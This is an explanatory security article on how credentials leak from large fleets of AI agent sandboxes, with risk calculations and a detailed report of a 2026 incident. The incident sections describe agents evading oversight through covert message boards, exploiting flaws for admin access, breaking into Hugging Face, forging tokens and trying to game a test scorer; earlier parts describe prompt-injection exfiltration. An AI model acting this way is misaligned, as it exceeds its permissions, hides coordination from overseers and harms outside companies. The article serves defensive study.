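# How credentials leak from large fleets of AI agent sandboxes

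## What credentials does an agent sandbox hold, and what can read them?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a command shell, and reads what they return. Companies use agents for work such as writing and testing software. The code an agent runs may be wrong or hostile, so operators usually confine it to a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. The agent also needs credentials to do useful work. A credential is any secret that grants access, such as a password, a private key, or an API key (which a program presents to use another program's services). A credential placed inside the sandbox can leak out of it.

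To fix a bug, a coding agent might clone a private repository (download a copy of a company's code from a hosting service such as GitHub), install the software packages the code depends on, and open a pull request (a proposed change for a person to review). It calls a model API to decide each step. A run is one agent doing one such task in one sandbox. A fleet is many runs going at once on shared infrastructure, and its operator often gives every run the same credential.

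### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines as the program that sends the model a request, carries out the actions in the reply and sends back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and posts it to the model API with an authorisation header (the line of a web request that carries the key). The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one task, and each prompt repeats the earlier content until the harness condenses it.

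If a command prints a key, the key becomes part of the prompt, and the harness sends it to the model provider with every later request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places that receive copies: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes a vault for such secrets, but the list follows from how the agent loop works.

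### What the bug fix needs

The run needs a GitHub token to clone the repository, push a branch and open the pull request. To work with GitHub's command-line tool, a classic personal access token needs at least the scopes (permissions) `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*. The `repo` scope gives read and write access to every repository the token's owner can write to. A run that needs one repository may therefore hold a token that can read and write all of them. GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens, which an owner can restrict to chosen repositories.

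The agent uses the model API key to call its model, and the operator pays for those calls. A thief with the key can spend the operator's money and may gain other access too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes two keys for its hosted agents. The application key can start sessions, run models and, if the operator adds the permission, manage vaults of stored secrets. The environment key can only connect a sandbox to the service. OpenAI tells operators to keep the application key out of the sandbox. The environment key has to be in the sandbox, and OpenAI warns that the agent's code can read it.

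Public packages need no login, but private ones require a token for the package registry, the server that distributes them. If that token also has publishing rights, anyone who holds it can release new versions under the company's name. The sandbox also holds credentials that the bug fix doesn't need, such as a database password in the project's settings file or the permissions that the operator attached to the underlying cloud machine.

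Most of these are bearer credentials. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use. The receiving service does not check who is presenting it.

### Where a credential sits

Agent sandboxes usually hold credentials in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys this way, unencrypted, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). On Linux, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*). A key that the operator sets for the agent's shell therefore reaches every command the shell starts, including the test suite, the package manager and any install script it launches.

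Other processes running under the same user account can normally read a key stored in an environment variable too, because Linux exposes each process's starting environment as a file (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_environ(5)*, 2026) and they usually pass its permission check. The file does not reflect later changes, so a program that reads its key and then deletes the variable leaves the key in the file.

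In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, ordinary variables last for the whole task, but values that the developer marks as secrets are available only to the setup scripts and are removed before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The agent's shell therefore can't read the secrets, but a package installed during setup can, because its install script runs before they are removed.

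Operators also mount files, which means making a file or folder from outside appear inside the sandbox. File permissions then decide who can read it. Where everything in the sandbox runs under one account, the answer is the agent's shell, its child processes, installed packages and whatever else is running. Often nobody meant to hand over a secret at all, and it came in with the code. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to exclude or clean before mounting a code folder:

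- `.env`, which holds API keys and database passwords
- `.npmrc` and `.pypirc`, which hold package registry tokens
- files ending in `.pem` or `.key`, which hold private keys

Mounting the folder read-only does not help, since reading is all a thief needs to do.

Command-line tools add their own login files. GitHub's tool saves its token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if there is no store. Bare containers rarely have one, so in a sandbox the token is usually in plain text. Git can keep passwords in `~/.git-credentials`, and the Amazon cloud tools keep access keys in `~/.aws/credentials`. Any code that can read a mounted file can also read these files. Unlike mounted files, they are in the same location on every machine, so malicious code does not have to search for them.

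Joshi calls these secrets by place and argues that a harness should hide them from every tool in every mode. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, does not yet do this. One common reason for such gaps is that the harness sandboxes shell commands but not its other tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule denying access to a credential covers shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in file tools, local tool servers or hooks (scripts that run on set events), according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and that outside tool servers have to enforce their own limits.

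A program holds a copy of a credential in memory while using it, wherever the credential came from. Under Linux's classic rules, a user can examine the memory of any of their own processes. *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes this as a weakness because one compromised program can extract credentials from the others. If the harness runs in the sandbox under the same account as the agent's shell, the shell can read the harness's memory and find the model API key.

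Yama, an optional kernel security module, can restrict which processes may attach to others. At setting 1, a process may attach to its own descendants but not to its parent, so a shell that the harness started cannot attach to the harness. Setting 2 allows only administrators to attach, and setting 3 forbids attaching entirely. A program can also opt out of inspection, as the login helper ssh-agent does. But Yama's settings restrict only attaching, and reading the environment file requires a lesser permission. If the harness received its key as an environment variable, setting 1 stops the shell from reading the key in the harness's memory but not from reading it in the environment file.

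Unlike the credentials above, those from the metadata service need not be on the sandbox's disk or in its environment beforehand. The service is a local address in a cloud machine that gives temporary credentials to code running there. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, built its version so that customers would not have to copy long-lived keys onto machines, and the credentials it supplies rotate frequently, which makes them safer than a key in a file. But code only has to be running on the machine to get them. AWS warns in its documentation that authentication does not protect the data and that potentially any software on the machine can view it. The agent's shell, a child process and a newly installed package can all make the request unless the operator blocks the address, and separate user accounts do not prevent this by themselves. Blocking is feasible. In the Corvic sandbox that Kenney and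 colleagues probed in September 2026, requests to the Amazon and Google metadata addresses timed out after six seconds.

### Why the sandbox does not protect the secret

A sandbox protects the host from the code inside. A virtual machine does this by running its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so that a flaw in that kernel does not directly compromise the host. Other designs intercept the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Neither approach protects a credential inside the sandbox from code running in the same sandbox. OpenAI says of its own product that a secret kept in a secure store is still exposed to the agent's code once the operator injects it into the sandbox.

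The harness also cannot monitor what a subprocess does once a command passes control to it. This matters because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out.

In Anthropic's first design for its hosted agents, the harness, the credentials and the code that the model wrote shared one container. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the tokens stored there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the harness and the tokens out of the container.

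Limits on network traffic make it harder to steal a secret, but not impossible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outside party reported in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Cowork's egress allowlist, the list of network destinations its sandbox may contact, had to include Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, since the upload went to an allowed destination. Cowork keeps the user's login credentials outside its virtual machine, so those were not at risk, but an `.env` file in the workspace could have been uploaded the same way.

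### Possessing a credential and using it

Much of this exposure is unnecessary because the agent rarely needs to know the secret. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, written for the agent-software company LangChain, Loganathan (2026) argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential", meaning the ability to call a particular API, not the credential itself.

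An attacker who possesses a bearer token can copy it to another machine and use it for everything it permits until it expires or the operator revokes it. If the attacker can only use the token through the run, they are limited to the operations the run allows and lose access when it ends.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a setup in which Git logs in from inside the sandbox with a limited credential made for that purpose. A service outside the sandbox, a form of credential-injecting proxy, checks the request, for instance that the push goes to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. Anthropic's account of its hosted agents says that the repository's token is placed in the local Git settings and that the agent never handles it, but leaves unclear whether other code in the sandbox could read it. An ordinary Git setup with a token in the repository's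 address stores the token in plain text.

A program may also be able to use a secret that it cannot read. The helper program ssh-agent keeps a private key in memory and signs login requests for other programs. Joshi lists it among the gaps in a sandbox because a command can reach it through its socket (a local communication channel) without reading any file.

As Kenney and colleagues put it, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an operation that is authorised and destructive. An injected instruction could make the bug-fixing agent push sabotaged code to the branch it has permission to change. The operator would then have to undo a bad commit, even though no token had been stolen.

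### Four ways out

When a credential is inside the sandbox, Loganathan counts every "tool call, package install, log line, and file write" as a possible exposure path. LangChain sells a proxy as the remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The list is still sound, because each item is either code that can read the secret or a place where a copy can be stored. If a fleet shares a credential, any single run can leak it for all the others.

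| Exposure path | What triggers it | Who receives the secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | A command prints the credential, or an injected instruction makes the agent send it somewhere | The model provider, through the next prompt, or the attacker's server |
| Package install | An install script reads the environment or login files | Whoever controls the package |
| Log line | The harness or a tool records a command, a request header or an error that contains the credential | Anyone with access to the logs, including an outside logging company |
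| File write | The agent copies the credential into code, a settings file or a commit | Anyone who can read the repository or the saved files |

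## How does the number of concurrent runs change the damage from one leaked key?

Adding runs to a fleet raises the expected damage from leaks because each run is another chance for a key to leak. If the runs share one key, each added run can also extend that key's access to more resources, such as another repository or database, so a single leak exposes more. Loganathan argues that keys inside sandboxes become more dangerous as the number of runs grows, but gives no figures. In a review of three agent security flaws, GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, makes a similar distinction between the trick that fools the agent, which determines whether an incident starts, and the agent's access, which determines how much damage follows.

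### More chances to leak

Call the chance that one run leaks its key p. The run keeps the key safe with probability 1 − p. If the runs leak independently of each other, the chance that all N of them keep it safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one run leaks is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

No published study appears to have measured p, the chance that a single run leaks a key, so the figures below use 1 in 10,000 as an illustration. With that value, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for a fleet of 100 runs, 9.5% for 1,000 runs, and 63% for 10,000 runs. In a small fleet of N runs, the chance is close to N × p, so ten times as many runs means nearly ten times the chance. The growth slows in larger fleets because a probability can't exceed 100%.

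An operator can also use the formula to find how small p has to be. To keep the chance of any leak below 1% across 10,000 runs, p must be no more than about one in a million.

N is the number of runs that hold the key while it is valid, which can be far more than the number running at once. An operator who starts a new batch of 100 sandboxes every hour makes 72,000 runs in 30 days. If all of those runs use the same key, the chance that at least one leaks it is over 99.9%.

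### More behind each leak

A unit for the damage is the task-hour: one task's repository and services, open to a thief for one hour. Suppose that all N runs hold the same key, which opens everything that any of the N tasks needs and stays valid for 30 days, or 720 hours. Its expected exposure is the chance of a leak, times the number of tasks it opens, times the hours it lasts:

[1 − (1 − p)^N] × N × 720

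Now suppose that each run has its own key, which opens only that run's task and expires after an hour. Each leaked key adds one task-hour, and the expected number of leaked keys is N × p, so the expected exposure is simply N × p. (A second leak of the shared key adds nothing, since the thief can already open everything.)

For 100 runs, the expected exposure is about 716 task-hours with the shared key and 0.01 task-hours with per-run keys. For 10,000 runs, it rises to about 4.55 million task-hours with the shared key and 1 with per-run keys.

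These are upper bounds for a leak that happens on the first day and goes unnoticed. If the operator revokes the key after 24 hours, the figure for 100 runs falls from 716 to about 24. A thief may also not find everything the key opens, or have time to use it. But the bounds cover only a single batch of runs. If an operator runs a new batch on the same 100 repositories every hour for a month, the expected exposure is about 62,000 task-hours with a shared key and 7.2 with per-run keys, allowing for leaks that come late in the month.

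An operator can split the key, shorten its life, or do both. The table gives the expected exposure in task-hours for each combination, with p still at 1 in 10,000.

| Runs | Shared key, 720 hours | Shared key, 1 hour | Per-run keys, 720 hours | Per-run keys, 1 hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 716 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 68,500 | 95 | 72 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.55 million | 6,300 | 720 | 1 |

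With 100 concurrent runs, shortening the shared key's life to an hour limits the damage from a leak more than giving each run its own 30-day key. With 10,000 runs, separate keys limit it more, and the two measures are about equal at 750 runs.

### Squared growth, and when it stops

When leaks are rare, the chance of a leak is about N × p, so the shared key's exposure is about 720 × p × N². With ten times as many runs, a leak is about ten times as likely and exposes ten times as much, so the exposure grows roughly a hundredfold. From 100 to 1,000 runs, the actual increase is 96-fold.

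Once a leak is almost certain, its probability can barely increase, so exposure grows only in proportion to N. This change happens gradually around N = 1/p, which is 10,000 runs in this example. Going from 100,000 to 1 million runs therefore increases exposure only tenfold.

Expected exposure grows with the square of the number of runs only if the key opens more as the fleet grows. If a key opens the same 100 repositories however many runs hold it, its expected exposure is 716 task-hours with 100 runs and about 45,500 with 10,000, instead of 4.55 million. Beyond that it levels off, because only the chance of a leak can still grow, and that chance can't exceed 100%.

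Some shared keys expose the same things however many runs use them. A leaked classic GitHub token, for example, exposes every repository its owner can write to. Adding runs makes a leak more likely but doesn't widen that access. With a model API key, a spending limit caps what a thief can use, but operators have to raise the limit as the fleet grows.

### How long keys and runs last

Thirty days is an assumption, and many keys last much longer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the secrets in public code that the company confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A key that works for three years has about 36 times the exposure of one that works for 30 days. Long-lived keys are also common in agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP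 servers (programs that provide tools to agents), 53% of which relied on static API keys or personal access tokens.

The one-hour life of a per-run key is closer to practice, at least in training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and tests its agents. In a sample of 40,000 sandboxes, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for small virtual machines, but 1% lasted more than three hours. A fixed one-hour key would still work after most of these sandboxes had shut down, but would expire too early for the longest-running ones. Ideally, the key should expire when its run ends, with a way to renew it for long runs.

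### One event that reaches every run

The calculations so far treat leaks as independent, meaning that one run's leak does not make another's more likely. This is often untrue in real fleets because runs install from the same package mirror and use the same harness, so one poisoned package or faulty harness update can expose every run's key at once.

Concurrent runs also start from the same images, the prepared file systems from which sandboxes are built. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon built for training agents. An average training job used about 26,000 sandboxes but only 24 to 88 task images, so each image was used by hundreds of sandboxes. At DeepSeek, most task-specific images served only a few sandboxes in each job, but the layers underneath were shared much more widely. In one week, the company's virtual machines used 53,590 different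 workspaces on top of two base images. A flaw in one of those base images could affect a large part of the fleet.

A defence can also fail in many sandboxes at once. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as blocked from the internet, and all six could reach it. The label had no effect, and only a modified version of the software installed the block. An operator who relied on the label to stop stolen keys from leaving would have been wrong about every affected sandbox.

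The largest measured case of correlated theft was the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign in late 2025, which spread through poisoned software packages and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 compromised machines. The campaign did not involve agents, but 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners, which build and test code automatically. These runners resemble agent sandboxes more than developers' laptops do, since they also run unattended and install packages with credentials at hand.

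Suppose that a single event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the key from every run at once, and that no other leaks occur. For 10,000 runs, the expected exposure is 720 task-hours with a shared key and 1 with per-run keys. The advantage of per-run keys is now a factor of 720, down from about 4.55 million, and comes entirely from their shorter lifetime. Their narrower scope no longer helps, because a thief who takes all 10,000 keys can open everything that the shared key would have opened.

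The averages don't show how large a single loss can be. With per-run keys and independent leaks, a bad day means losing a few keys. With a correlated leak, the fleet almost always loses nothing, but once in 10,000 times it loses 10,000 keys and 10,000 task-hours. With a shared key, it would lose 7.2 million task-hours in the same event. A real fleet faces both kinds of leak, so its operator has to add the two risks.

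Few events affect every run, and per-run keys keep part of their scope advantage over a shared key when some runs are unaffected. If only one run in ten installs a poisoned package, the thief gets a tenth of the keys when each run has its own, but still gets the shared key when all runs use one. The scope advantage is then 7,200 to one.

The advantage of short-lived keys depends on the compromise being brief. If the poisoned package stays in the mirror all month, it can steal each new key as the operator issues it, giving the thief continuous access even though no key lasts more than an hour. Once the operator removes the package, the last stolen keys expire within the hour, whereas a stolen shared key would keep working until somebody revoked it.

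### Tracing misuse and stopping the fleet

When runs share a key, nobody can trace its use to a particular run, a problem that task-hours don't measure. A service that receives a bearer credential can record which key was used and usually the network address it came from. If 10,000 runs use the same key, often through the same network gateway, those records don't identify the run that made a request. *Agent Authenticator* lists missing attribution among four kinds of failure that recur across five security incidents. It mainly discusses services that can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for, but a shared key causes the same problem between runs.

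Sharing one key across many runs slows the investigation of a leak. The operator may know that someone used the key from an unfamiliar address but not which run leaked it, so every run that ever held the key could be the source. Misuse is also harder to notice. If a run has its own key and normally makes 50 requests, a sudden jump to 5,000 stands out, but the same 5,000 requests are easy to miss in the traffic of a whole fleet.

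Separate keys solve this only if somebody records their use. Sandman now requires a different token for each sandbox before it will accept commands from outside. Amazon added this requirement after a check showed that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. The tokens help keep intruders out, but the service keeps no request logs, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that past use therefore can't be traced.

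Revoking a shared key also stops every run that depends on it. If 10,000 one-hour runs are halfway through on average and can't resume, the operator loses about 5,000 hours of agent work. Replacing the key without stopping the runs is difficult if sandboxes hold it in an environment variable, because programs that are already running keep the old value. The operator could let the current runs finish before revoking the key, but that gives the thief up to another hour of access to everything the key opens. If each run has its own key and the operator keeps good records, revoking the leaked key stops only one run.

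Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for a package mirror. After a break-in, OpenAI took the mirror offline and revoked its agents' credentials on July 5, 2026. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Taking the mirror offline would have interrupted work anyway, so the two-day gap does not show how much disruption the revocation alone caused.

An operator who suspects a leak but isn't sure may hesitate to revoke a key if doing so would stop thousands of runs, and the key keeps working in the meantime. Sharing a key can therefore prolong exposure as well as widen it. The calculation above doesn't include this delay.

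### How large fleets are

Published fleet sizes from 2026 range from about a thousand runs to several hundred thousand. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes took part in unsanctioned activity during one week of July. This is a total for the week, not a concurrent count, and it excludes agents that did not take part. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a capacity of up to 10,000 parallel sandboxes. Amazon's Sandman peaked at 11,858 sandboxes, each with only a tenth of a processor core. Over two weeks, it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training jobs.

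DeepSeek's platform is much larger. One unit of about 160 machines has run some 380,000 sandboxes at once and handles about 3 million a day, with up to 32,000 for a single job. Weld and Adams report in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds* that Modal, which rents out sandboxes, supports up to 50,000 at once per customer. Modal has also run a million together as a demonstration, but that million is partly advertising and measures the platform's capacity rather than what any customer has needed.

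The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each of these sizes, assuming that every sandbox holds the same key and that p is 1 in 10,000.

| Operator | Sandboxes | What the number counts | Chance of at least one leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,200 | Agents involved in one incident over a week | 11% |
| Alibaba | 10,000 | Stated capacity | 63% |
| Amazon | 11,858 | Peak at one time | 69% |
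| DeepSeek | 32,000 | Largest request by a single job | 96% |
| Modal | 50,000 | Maximum per customer at one time | 99% |
| DeepSeek | 380,000 | Peak in one unit of the platform | Almost 100% |

For DeepSeek, 32,000 is probably a more useful figure than 380,000, because separate jobs have less reason to share a key. Many of these sandboxes may also hold no valuable credentials. Most of the figures come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results, and these tasks often need no outside service. In Sandman, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox does not receive the login token that the cluster software can supply, and the coding tasks have no outgoing network access by default. Agents that work on a company's real repositories are usually harder to run without credentials, and operators publish much less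 about the size of those fleets.

If all 3 million of DeepSeek's daily sandboxes held a key, the chance p that any given sandbox leaks its key would have to be no more than about 1 in 300 million to keep the chance of a leak in a day below 1%. Giving each run its own key would also be demanding, because the platform can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second and the service issuing keys would have to keep up.

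### What is known about p

The chance p that a run leaks its key depends on what the run does and who is trying to attack it. It is roughly the chance that the run meets an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, plus the chance that the run leaks its key by accident. Existing studies measure parts of p, or something close to it, in different units.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) provides the closest figure to a rate per run. It covers 230,935 logged sessions of an open-source agent for security testing. In 1,059 of them (0.46%), the user had pasted at least one credential into the prompt, which sent it to the model provider and into the session logs. That rate is 46 times the illustrative value of p, and 100 independent runs at that rate would have a 37% chance of at least one leak. But these users gave secrets to the agent themselves, whereas p concerns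 secrets that get out of a sandbox. Security testers also handle more credentials than most users, and the sessions were not independent, since the 17 that contained GitHub tokens came from only four usernames.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. A run may make several commits or none, and the secret may not be one the operator gave the agent. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the difference, because developers still decide what to publish.

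In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models made-up account details and exposed the models to phishing pages, which imitate a real service to collect passwords. Every model submitted private information to a phishing page in some runs, including when its only instruction was to sort an inbox. These results help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but estimating p also requires knowing how often ordinary runs meet such an attack. A coding agent in a sandbox may rarely see a login page.

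*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) looked for accidental leaks in ClawHub, a public registry of skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the registry, for possibly printing a credential where the model would read it. The researchers checked the 433 with the clearest signs and confirmed 22 real leaks. They call this a lower bound, and a sample from another 652 flagged skills suggests that around 70 of those also leak. These figures count skills rather than exposed keys, and a popular skill could expose keys in thousands of runs while an unused one exposes none. Faulty skills are another way for leaks to be correlated, since every run that executes the same code can print its key.

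To get better measurements, researchers would need to agree on what to count. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and lists shared security benchmarks among the open problems. Operators of large fleets could estimate p from their own incident records, but they would have to detect the leaks first.

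The choice between shared and per-run keys depends little on the leak probability p. While independent leaks are rare, p scales both exposures equally, so a shared key has about 720 × N times the exposure of per-run keys. For 100 runs, the ratio is about 72,000 if p is 1 in 10,000 and still about 58,000 if p is 0.46%. An operator does need p to decide how much to spend on either arrangement.

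## What happened when OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the months before, many of OpenAI's research sandboxes had shared one credential for an internal package mirror. The agents already had this credential, used it in ways OpenAI had not intended, and carried on after OpenAI withdrew it. No outsider is known to have stolen it.

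The mirror ran Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. It fetched and stored software packages so that sandboxes did not have to contact the internet directly. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the sharing was by design. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. JFrog and Hugging Face have since issued fixes. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws.

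### Notes on the package mirror

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It saved a note to Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. They did this using only the shared credential, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's list of events describes the credential as a reader credential, but the agents could write with it.

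The runs were supposed to be separate, but an agent in one sandbox could now pass information to agents in all the others. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

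On June 26, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They combined the ordinary shared credential with a flaw in Artifactory to get an administrator token, then used it to create two administrator accounts that would keep working after the token expired. Until July 4, the agents ran commands on the mirror and posted results and credentials on the message board.

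OpenAI had a chance to stop this early, on June 27, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on July 4. The next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator access and took the mirror offline.

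Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and brought a rebuilt mirror online. The incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

### The message board returns

Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the mirror came online, agents reached the internet through it using a different flaw. By that evening they also had a new message board that used folder names on the mirror as messages.

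Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that creating these folders required only the permissions needed to install packages. A mirror is hard to make truly read-only because it keeps copies of what it fetches. On another board that day, agents requested web pages with made-up names, and the mirror stored the names where other agents could see them.

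OpenAI's changes made some difference. On July 9, agents obtained one-year access tokens from the mirror without logging in, but their later attempts to become administrators failed. They regained administrator access on July 13 through another flaw.

The original board may also have influenced the model. OpenAI says the agents behind the new board had been trained while the original one existed. In training records, it found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board on Artifactory a more obvious idea, and removing the credential could not undo that training.

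OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, powered the rest.

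These counts are approximate. The investigators estimate that their records contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The records were too long to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. The counts start after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, so they show how many agents organised themselves without it. There is no comparable published count for May and June.

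### What the stolen credentials opened

The agents were looking for a way to cheat on ExploitGym. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they sought data on Hugging Face that might reveal how the automated scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the board, where other runs could use them. Greenblatt describes this find as two working credentials, and neither account explains the difference.

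Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its environment variables, which included production credentials. Those credentials were also on the message board 26 minutes later. A separate run used one of them to obtain cloud storage credentials. An agent running GPT-5.6 took another from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset.

Later that day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, eventually reaching 41 of them. The credentials they found there gave widely varying levels of access. One of the most powerful belonged to a connector, an internal service that manages access to clusters (groups of machines that run containers). According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which draws on Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, Hugging Face used this one credential across clusters and gave it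 full administrator rights. Hugging Face says the agent had administrator access to two clusters within one second.

OpenAI describes that step more narrowly, saying the connector credential let the agent list about 54 destinations and gave it administrator-equivalent access to view a cluster's inventory, but not to change anything. The two companies may be describing different moments, since OpenAI also reports that soon afterwards agents created their own containers in two connected clusters.

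The connector credential was stored in an object with 136 keys. The same object contained a key for Hugging Face's private network, which ran on Tailscale's software. Tailscale (2026) reports that the attacker used one stolen credential to add 181 machines to the network, without exploiting any flaw in Tailscale's product. A single-use key would have admitted only one machine. Access to the network let the agents get past restrictions protecting Hugging Face's source code, and they downloaded four private repositories.

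The agents also stole a signing key, which a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine, so they could forge tokens that the service would accept. They used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. They used another stolen key to change a private code repository and open a draft pull request, but none of their code reached a release.

Some credentials were much less useful:

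- **Server credentials:** These were temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service. They worked, but an agent could use them only to read information about one machine and the container running on it. Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.
- **An expired token:** One agent considered using a stolen token for a code-hosting service, but the token had already expired.
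- **Revoked credentials:** Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. One agent then told the others on the board that its token no longer worked.

Expiry did not always help, because a token could outlast the whole escalation. Some of the tokens that agents obtained inside Hugging Face lasted 24 hours, according to trackr.live, and allowed the holder to create containers anywhere in a cluster. The agents went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several clusters in under 13 hours.

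The damage to customers was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement from Hugging Face that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. The agents also read some operational records of customers' search queries.

Other people could also access the stolen material, because the agents had used public Hugging Face repositories to store files and pass them between runs. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that outside researchers catalogued 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510, including largely intact stolen files. OpenAI says that agents also uploaded temporary server credentials to a dataset that was public at the time. Anyone who found the dataset could have copied the credentials.

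### A later run picks up the key

On July 13, agents stole the signing key from OpenAI's own Artifactory and used it to make themselves an administrator token. They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens in an area of the mirror that anyone with access to the mirror could read without logging in.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation found this material. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. Cancelling the first forged token would not have prevented this, because the agents could keep making new ones. OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key, but it had not yet discovered the theft.

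From there, the agents gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had begun reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37.

### How the companies responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. At that point, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

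OpenAI learned of this on July 20, when staff investigating the previous day's alert found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in there.

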